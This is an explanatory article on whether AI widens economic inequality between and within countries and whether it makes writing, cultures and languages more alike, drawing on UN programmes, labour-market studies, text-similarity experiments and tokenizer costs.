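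Chips become an obstacle when a country wants more than chatbots. A health ministry that wants AI to read X-rays can rent computing power abroad, which means paying in foreign currency and sending patients' data out of the country. Or it can build a data centre, which requires imported chips, a steady power supply and usually a lot of water for cooling. The ministry also needs engineers to adapt and test the software, and they can often earn far more abroad.

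Even a country that overcomes all this may not keep the gains. Suppose a clothing exporter in Lesotho saves $10,000 a year by using AI to process orders. If the software costs $3,000, most of the saving stays in the country. If the supplier has no serious competitor, it may charge $9,000, leaving the exporter $1,000. The supplier passes some of its income to data centre owners and chipmakers, who are mostly in other rich countries. In a policy brief, UNCTAD pointed out that Apple, Nvidia and Microsoft were each worth more than $3 trillion at the end of 2024, comparable to Africa's gross domestic product. The comparison gives a fair idea of where investors expect the money to go, though it exaggerates, because a share price reflects the profits investors expect over many years and GDP measures one year's output.

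Economists at the International Monetary Fund projected in 2025 that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. UNDP compares the danger of widening inequality to the "Great Divergence" of the 19th century. In 1800 most countries were poor and incomes hardly differed between regions, but by 1900 the industrial powers were far ahead. The parallel is imperfect because a clinic with an internet connection can rent some of the best AI models in the world, while a weaver in 1850 had no similar access to British mills.

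### Could cheap models close the gap?

A country can use AI heavily without having invented it. The United States builds more leading models than any other country, but it ranked 21st in Microsoft's table of AI use in the second quarter, at 33 per cent. The United Arab Emirates ranked first, at about 70 per cent.

Open-weight models make this easier. Their developers publish the numbers that a model has learned in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify it without paying for each question. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a US Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), reports that these models, many of them Chinese, are quickly becoming more capable. Fewer than 6 per cent of American consumers who use AI had chosen one by March 2026, but open models can help even people who never use them. The exporter's supplier could not charge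 $9,000 if a local firm offered to install a free model for $4,000.

AI is also getting cheaper. The Federal Reserve paper cites an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a task that costs $9 today would cost $1 in two years if suppliers passed on the savings.

The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends that developing countries adapt affordable "small AI" to particular tasks, such as identifying crop diseases from photographs, and leave the most advanced models to others. The UN's scientific panel on AI came to a similar view in November 2026. It found documented benefits from task-specific systems in health and agriculture, according to the *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary by UNIN, a network of UN innovation staff.

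This is a good argument that poorer countries can catch up in using AI, but a much weaker one that they can catch up in owning it. A free model still needs chips, electricity and someone to maintain it, and its developer may stop publishing new versions. The same fall in costs also helps the richest companies. A country could use AI as much as rich countries do and still send much of the income from it abroad.

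### What the UN has set up

Gill's office leads the UN's work on funding wider access to AI. In the Global Digital Compact, governments asked the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options" to build AI capacity (UN, *Objective 5.9*). Guterres has since called for a Global Fund on AI, with a target of $3 billion, to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. In a speech published by the United Nations, he said this was less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue. That is less than 50 cents for each person in the developing world, and a single very large data centre can cost several times as much as the whole fund.

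The $3 billion is a target, and contributions are voluntary. The options in Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* include donations from cryptocurrency exchanges, bonds that raise money now against donors' later pledges, and debt forgiveness for countries that spend the savings on AI capacity. These options suggest the UN does not expect rich governments to fill the fund alone.

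Other programmes are further along:

- Member states have agreed to form a global network for sharing training and expertise on AI.
- On 21 September 2026, three weeks before the interview, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies launched a "blueprint" that takes a government through the steps of writing and costing a national AI strategy. Lesotho is the first country to use it, starting with access to computing power. According to UNCTAD, fewer than a third of developing countries have an AI strategy.
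- UNDP and the African Development Bank are moving their "AI 10 Billion Initiative" from launch to delivery, according to UNDP (2026). The name refers to the dollars they hope to raise. They will begin with five countries, as reported by Whitehead (2026), in *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*. The bank projects that widespread adoption could add up to $1 trillion to Africa's economy.

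The marketing chief of G42, an Emirati AI company, spoke at the Lesotho launch, and a manager of Microsoft's data centres chaired the discussion. Lesotho may well need what such companies sell. But a small government negotiating with them needs its own experts to judge the price, so training officials may be worth more than a first batch of chips.

These programmes focus on access and can do little about how a company divides its gains between staff and shareholders. Governments influence that division through taxes, labour law and competition policy.

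### Help for the weakest workers

The best-known evidence that AI can reduce inequality at work is a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond of 5,179 customer-support agents at a software company. The company gave the agents an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. Some agents got it months before others, so the researchers could compare people with and without it. Agents with the assistant resolved 14 per cent more problems per hour on average. Novices and low-skilled agents improved by 34 per cent, while the most skilled and experienced gained almost nothing.

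The assistant seems to have passed on the habits of the best agents. The review *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) notes that less-skilled agents began to write more like highly skilled ones. Agents also apparently learned from using the assistant. When it broke down, those who had used it still worked faster than before they got it, according to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026).

ChatGPT also narrowed the gap between workers on professional writing tasks, and in three field experiments at large firms, a coding assistant helped less experienced developers most. But consultants who used GPT-4 on a problem beyond its abilities were 19 per cent less likely to solve it correctly, and beginners are less likely to notice such mistakes. At the Chinese retailer Alibaba, AI shortened support chats and raised customers' ratings, but no fewer customers came back within three days to try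 again, and the tool disrupted the work of the best agents. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), which reports that experiment, therefore suggests that a gap can also narrow because the best workers do worse.

All these studies compare people who have jobs. They cannot show how many people an employer will hire once each worker gets more done, or who keeps the money saved.

### Twenty agents and an AI assistant

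Suppose a call centre employs 12 beginners, who resolve 300 cases a month each, and eight experienced agents, who resolve 400. They handle 6,800 cases a month in total, and clients pay $15 per case. An AI assistant then raises each beginner's output by a third, to 400, but doesn't change the experienced agents' output. If the number of cases stays the same, 17 agents can do the work. The company doesn't replace three beginners who leave, and gives the other nine a raise.

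The table leaves out rent and other costs.

| Per month | Before AI | With AI, same demand | With AI, lower price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per case | $15 | $15 | $13 |
| Cases | 6,800 | 6,800 | 8,000 |
| Agents | 20 | 17 | 20 |
| Beginner's pay | $3,000 | $3,200 | $3,200 |
| Experienced agent's pay | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Total wages | $68,000 | $60,800 | $70,400 |
| AI supplier | $0 | $3,400 | $4,000 |
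| Left for the owners | $34,000 | $37,800 | $29,600 |
| Workers' share of revenue | 67% | 60% | 68% |

If demand at the call centre stays the same, the pay gap between beginners and experienced agents shrinks from $1,000 to $800, so a study of the remaining staff would find less inequality. But three people lose their jobs, and workers' share of revenue falls from 67 to 60 per cent, while the owners and the AI supplier gain. If the call centre is in Manila and the supplier is in California, some of the money also leaves the Philippines.

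In the last column's scenario, competition instead forces the price down to $13, so clients send more work and the company needs all 20 agents again. Customers get most of the benefit, and the owners do worse than before. The effect on workers therefore depends heavily on how much more people buy when a service gets cheaper, and on whether companies have to compete for customers.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

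Payroll records suggest that something like what the middle column describes may be happening to young Americans. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They grouped occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over, and compared employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, with June 2026.

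Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the shortfall was 15 per cent. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment at the firms in the sample rose by about 6 per cent.

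Companies mostly did this by hiring fewer young people, as the imaginary call centre did, and base pay has hardly changed. The job losses were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in those where people mainly use it to help them work.

It is uncertain how much of this AI caused. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gap of 18 percentage points for young workers between the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and the fifth least exposed, but it halved to nine when they accounted for how many people in each occupation had been to college. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may be hurting graduates in particular, since language models are good at the written, standardized knowledge that colleges teach. Some of the differences between occupations also began before ChatGPT, and the gap is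 smaller in national surveys. But higher interest rates and remote work, two popular alternative explanations, don't explain the gap.

AI helped beginners most in the call-centre study, while the payroll study found that employers hire fewer of them. Both findings can be true, because a company that gets more work from each beginner may need fewer beginners. In ten years, that company may have too few experienced people to promote.

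### The shocks Gill expects

The wider American economy shows little so far of the upheaval that Gill predicts. Carollo and colleagues describe the effects on employment as small and mixed, with some evidence of harm to people early in their careers, and think most of the transition is still ahead. The United States had more software developers than ever in 2025, even though AI can do their work unusually well. Microsoft counts about 2.2 million, 8.5 per cent more than a year earlier, and suggests that demand for software has grown because it has become cheaper. Microsoft has an interest in that explanation because it sells AI coding tools, but the explanation fits the last column of the table.

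In October 2026 Microsoft offered voluntary buyouts to 60,000 employees, about 27 per cent of its workforce, according to Scripps News' *Microsoft offers a quarter of its global workforce voluntary buyouts* (2026). Microsoft was spending heavily on AI, and a company may cut its wage bill to pay for data centres, so the buyouts do not prove that AI can do those employees' jobs. The reason for the buyouts hardly matters to someone who leaves, but it matters to anyone forecasting what other employers will do.

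Creative workers, whom Gill singled out, often work freelance and don't appear in payroll data, so researchers have studied them through online job markets instead. Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu found that after image generators appeared, job posts for image creation fell by about 17 per cent compared with posts for work harder to automate. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found that freelancers in occupations such as writing and editing lost about 5 per cent of their monthly earnings after ChatGPT's release, and good past reviews did not protect them. These results come from the first generation of tools, which were much worse than today's, and from websites where clients buy small, separate jobs. A staff designer who also deals with clients may be safer than a freelancer who sells logos at $50 each, at least for now.

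### What would show that Gill is right?

Figures on who uses AI cannot establish that it deepens inequality, because people who use a chatbot don't necessarily earn more. According to the Federal Reserve paper, AI's effect on productivity is still small even in the United States, so it can hardly have changed the income gap between Americans and Malawians much yet. But if AI raised annual growth by one percentage point in rich countries and not in poor ones, the ratio between their incomes would increase by more than a fifth over 20 years.

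Researchers could test whether AI widens inequality by tracking incomes. Between countries, they could compare places that were equally poor in 2025 but adopted AI at different speeds, since comparing Norway with Niger would mostly measure how rich Norway already was. Gill's fear would look justified if the slow adopters fell behind, and more so if most of even the fast adopters' gains went to foreign suppliers. Within countries, if AI widens inequality, wages would make up a shrinking share of income in the industries that use AI most, and people who are 23 today would still earn less at 33 than earlier generations did at that age. The ADP data can eventually show what happens to young workers' pay, but not whether owners take a larger share of income, because payrolls don't record profits.

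Evidence that AI widens inequality would not prove that inequality is the greatest risk. Inequality can grow while everyone gains, as it would if AI raised poor people's incomes by 5 per cent and rich people's by 20. To rank inequality above cyberattacks or AI-designed weapons, Gill would need to show how many people end up worse off, and how badly. Comparing it with extinction would depend on probabilities that nobody can measure.

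Gill's best argument may be that inequality makes other risks harder to manage. A small country that depends on a single foreign supplier cannot inspect the AI it imports and is in a poor position to complain about it. According to UN Geneva, 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, were absent from global discussions of AI governance in 2025.

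## Does AI reduce cultural and linguistic diversity?

Gill also told Kommersant that AI may make cultures and languages more alike. People who share this fear often treat three claims as one: that texts people write with AI vary less, that people are coming to think alike, and that languages are dying out. Each could be true without the others. A Japanese office worker whose emails start to sound American may think as before, and a language can lose its last speakers even if none of them ever used a chatbot. Controlled experiments give good evidence that AI can make texts less varied. Researchers know much less about its effect on thought, and have yet to link the decline of any language to AI.

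### How a model could make writing more alike

A language model learns which words tend to follow which from an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. English accounts for more than two fifths of the pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, while Hindi, which has about 600 million speakers, accounts for roughly 0.2 per cent. When a sentence could continue in many ways, the model is more likely to produce continuations that were common in its training text, so its output tends to reflect the habits of people who write a lot online in English.

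Developers then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer a river as a metaphor for time, and 40 prefer a thief. A program that imitated the raters would offer the thief fairly often, but one trained only to please the average rater would choose the river every time. Developers usually penalize a model for straying too far from its earlier behaviour, which reduces the effect. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of many answers and found that the automated scorers developers use in such training match human ratings less well when people's tastes differ.

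The number of users matters too. An editor who likes river metaphors influences a few dozen writers, while a popular chatbot with the same tendency reaches hundreds of millions of people.

Some of the resulting text ends up on web pages that developers collect to train the next model. *From remembering to shaping* (2026), a study of people designing cultural heritage objects in virtual reality, repeats the argument that this loop steadily narrows how models represent cultures, but does not measure the effect. Whether the narrowing continues depends on how much new text people supply. Suppose 1 per cent of human texts contain a regional proverb, and the proverb appears half as often in each model's output as in its training text. If half the text for the next model comes from AI and half from people, the proverb's share falls to 0.75 per cent, then to 0.69 per cent in the next round, and settles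 at about 0.67 per cent, because people still use the proverb in 1 per cent of their texts. If all the new text came from AI, the share would halve each round and fall below 0.1 per cent after four rounds. It would also keep falling if people copied the AI's habits.

In 2024 experiments, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that models trained repeatedly on their own output deteriorate, losing rare material first. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that developers can prevent this by keeping the original human text and adding the AI text to it.

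Developers can do that more easily for English than for a language with little human text online. In September 2025, MIT Technology Review reported that volunteers on four African-language editions of Wikipedia estimated that 40 to 60 per cent of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. Wikipedia is one of the largest sources of text in many small languages, so a new translation program may learn the mistakes of older ones.

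### Do different models give the same answers?

To measure how alike two texts are, researchers usually turn each into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a program assigns so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then calculate the cosine of the angle between the lists *a* and *b*:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

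Jiang and colleagues put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per request from each. The average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. A Chinese model from DeepSeek and an American one from OpenAI both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a phone case.

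Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, think these figures look more dramatic than they are. The original paper compared them with pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of about 0.1. But any two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the typical similarity was already 0.70 to 0.72. Pairs in the original study still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as these pairs did, so part of the effect remains.

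In Schaeffer and colleagues' own test of 15 newer models, about 80 per cent of the metaphors for time involved a river. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may have picked up a human habit without exaggerating it. To find out, researchers need to compare the models' answers with people's. The team tried to collect answers from people online but suspected that AI had written most of them.

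*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by ten models with stories people posted on a Reddit writing forum. The models' stories were consistently more alike than the human ones. Telling a model what to avoid, or increasing the randomness of its word choices, did not make its stories much more varied.

### Better stories, less variety

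Similar answers from chatbots would matter less if people rewrote them thoroughly. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, tested this by giving some writers story ideas from a language model and letting others work alone. Readers found the stories with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and less creative writers gained most. But those stories resembled one another more than the stories people wrote alone.

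In *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the dispute about AI and creativity comes from confusing the novelty of one work with the diversity of many. If a chatbot suggests a lighthouse to ten writers, each may write a better story than usual, but the ten stories are likely to be more alike.

The 2024 result has held up. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, re-analysed 293 of the stories with three embedding programs and found the effect with all three, though it was somewhat smaller than in the original.

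The same paper casts doubt on claims that whole websites have become more uniform since ChatGPT. In an earlier study of six million comments, Liu had reported such a change among conservatives on a Reddit forum. But the embedding program gives long comments higher similarity scores than short ones, regardless of topic, and the average length had changed over the years. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of the same length, which removed any real convergence, they still got 81 per cent of the reported effect. Answers on two technical Stack Exchange sites also seemed to converge after ChatGPT's release, but they had only grown longer. Liu and Shu looked at 12 studies of change over time and could not verify that any had adjusted its similarity scores for length.

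AI can narrow variety in an experiment, but there is little reliable evidence that it has done so across the web. This may partly be because people outside laboratories use AI in many different ways. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026), participants could chat freely with an assistant while writing, which allowed for some of this variation. In one trial 200 people wrote short stories, and in another 400 people wrote sales pitches for a camera. The AI-assisted texts were significantly more alike on 19 of 28 tests. But the AI's first drafts were far more alike than the texts people submitted, so editing restored much of the variety. When the researchers paid for originality, people copied less from the AI and their pitches varied more, though still less than those of people without AI. Participants with more experience of AI copied more of its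 text, so practice alone may not solve the problem.

The effect on diversity also depends on whether the AI supplies the idea. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked native and non-native speakers of English to invent metaphors. The table shows how similar a metaphor is, on average, to the rest of its group, so lower numbers mean more variety.

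| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI supplies the idea | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI polishes the writer's explanation | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Without AI, non-native speakers contributed more varied metaphors than native speakers, perhaps because they could draw on expressions from two languages. That advantage almost disappeared when AI supplied the ideas, but remained when people thought of their own metaphors and AI only helped explain them, though the explanations became more alike. Non-native speakers who worked with the AI in their own language produced the most varied metaphors of anyone using AI, but they chose to do this, so they may have differed from the others in other ways.

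Readers rated writers higher when AI supplied the idea. Each writer therefore has a reason to use AI for ideas, even though doing so makes the whole collection more uniform.

A company that wants varied ideas from AI has more ways to get them. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human ideas for products that students might buy. AI ideas were seven times as likely to rank in the top tenth, but they varied less. Newer models did better, and combining models from several companies or giving them varied instructions made the ideas almost as varied as human ones. Schaeffer and colleagues had more modest success with metaphors. When they told models to write like a poet known for startling images, the most common idea appeared less often, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. Most of this research covers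 a few short tasks, as *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out, and people may behave differently when they write a novel or a wedding speech.

### Indian festivals and Japanese emails

None of these experiments shows that cultures are converging, because writers from one country can also become more alike. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) compared 60 Indians and 58 Americans. They all wrote in English about their favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and asked an imaginary boss for two weeks' leave. Some saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o as they typed. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

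The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. A program that guessed each writer's country was right 90.6 per cent of the time without AI and 83.5 per cent with it. For the emails alone, which contained no dishes or festivals that could reveal the writer's country, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 per cent. The Indians moved towards the Americans' usual style more than the Americans moved towards theirs. Indians who wrote about Diwali without AI mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while the AI-assisted essays tended to focus on sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

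The experiment was small, and its statistics overstate how certain its results are. The comparison without AI used 2,784 pairs of texts, but only 53 people wrote them, so one unusual writer affects many pairs. The experiment also provides little evidence that the suggestions changed what people chose to write about. Among the Indian participants, three of the 24 without AI wrote about Christmas, nearly the same share as the five of 36 with AI.

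A larger experiment suggests that AI drafts can make people's writing either more or less polite and apologetic. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write to a supervisor in their own languages. Each wrote one email alone, one from a direct AI draft and one from an indirect, apologetic AI draft. Without AI, the Japanese used more polite and apologetic phrases than the Americans. The Japanese used 3.7 fewer of these phrases per 100 words with the direct draft than when writing alone, while the Americans used 4.9 more with the apologetic draft. Drafts in the writers' usual style had little effect.

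On average, more than 85 per cent of the words in the final emails came from the draft, so the resemblance between them isn't surprising. The researchers had also picked the drafts that differed most in style, and they left out people who did not request both drafts, including 50 of 139 Americans. We therefore can't infer much about ordinary office life from the size of the shift. But all three models the researchers tried wrote more indirectly when prompted in Japanese, so an email program that follows local manners by default might not erode them much.

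### What a sentence costs

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single bytes. The tokenizer's vocabulary holds a limited number of tokens, and developers fill it with pieces that are common in their sample of text. A common English word gets its own token, but a word in a language that is rare in the sample has to be assembled from fragments. A single Gujarati letter takes up three bytes in the usual encoding, so it can require up to three tokens. Because most companies charge by the token, the same text can cost more to process in Gujarati than in English.

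When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in 2024, it published token counts for the same short greeting in 20 languages. The cost columns show what a health service would pay to process a million of these greetings at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens.

| Language | Tokens, older vocabulary | Cost | Tokens, GPT-4o | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27 | $270 | 24 | $240 |
| Hindi | 90 | $900 | 31 | $310 |
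| Gujarati | 145 | $1,450 | 33 | $330 |

Gujarati needed more than five times as many tokens as English with the older vocabulary, but less than one and a half times as many with the newer one. In 2023 Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues found that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Extra tokens raise the price, slow down answers and leave less room for long documents. Developers can reduce this disadvantage fairly easily if they care about a language, but most languages don't have a large market to give them a reason to.

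Answers are also less accurate in some languages. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 answered about 91 per cent of questions correctly in the Spanish version of a wide-ranging exam, 88 per cent in Swahili and 81 per cent in Yoruba, a West African language with tens of millions of speakers. Newer models may have narrowed the gap. The exam was translated from an American one that includes questions on American law and history, so a model could score well in Yoruba and still know little about Yoruba customs. It also covers only about 15 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages.

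Governments and universities have started building their own models. Swiss universities released Apertus in September 2025. Its training data covers more than 1,000 languages, and about 40 per cent of it is not in English. Singapore has funded models for Southeast Asian languages, and India has Bhashini, which Gill has praised. A local model will preserve local culture only if local people wrote much of its training text. A model trained on translations from English might describe Diwali in perfect Gujarati but from an outsider's view, as a time for sweets and gifts.

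### Do people think more alike?

*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) finds that AI can make students' essays better and more alike, and that a different prompt to the same model can make them more varied instead. Despite its title, the paper measures the structure of essays, and an essay is weak evidence of what its writer thinks. A student may accept an AI's outline to save time without adopting its way of reasoning.

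Some studies come closer to measuring thought. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues gave people a writing assistant that favoured one side of a debate about social media, and the users' opinions shifted towards that side. If millions of people used an assistant with the same slant, their views might converge, but the experiment measured opinions right after a single session. Yakura and colleagues reported in 2024 that speakers in academic YouTube videos were using words typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve", more often. Some may have been reading from scripts that AI had helped write, and people who use the same words can still hold different views.

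The claim that AI makes people think alike is plausible but largely untested. Researchers could get better evidence by following people for a year or more, giving some of them an AI assistant, and then asking everyone to solve problems and argue without it.

### What kills a language

More than 40 per cent of the world's languages are endangered, and the causes are much older than chatbots. A language usually dies because parents stop speaking it to their children, often after a school punished them for using it or an employer required another language. In a 2022 study of more than 6,500 languages, based on data that predate ChatGPT, Lindell Bromham and colleagues found that languages in regions with denser roads and more years of schooling were at greater risk. They estimated that about 1,500 languages could disappear by the end of the century.

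AI could add to this pressure. A teenager who gets better and cheaper help in English has one more reason to use it, and parents may conclude that the home language has no future. But AI systems can also do badly in languages that are not endangered, such as Yoruba. The languages closest to extinction often have so few speakers, most of them old, that chatbots can hardly be the main threat.

For some of these languages, AI may do more good than harm. In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, persuaded about 2,500 people to record more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. It used the recordings to train a program that transcribes Māori with a reported accuracy of 92 per cent, which makes decades of archived broadcasts much easier to search. In November 2025 Meta released a speech recognition system for more than 1,600 languages, including about 500 that no such system had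 covered before. For 78 per cent of the languages, it gets fewer than one character in ten wrong. That is good enough for a first transcript, but someone who knows the language still has to correct it.

The effect of AI translation is less clear. It lets people read a medical leaflet or deal with an office without giving up their own language, but it also gives outsiders less reason to learn that language.

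The last native speaker of Manx, the Celtic language of the Isle of Man, died in 1974. By then, enthusiasts had learned the language from the last native speakers and recorded them. A primary school on the island now teaches in Manx. Google added the language to its translation service in 2024, long after people had revived it.
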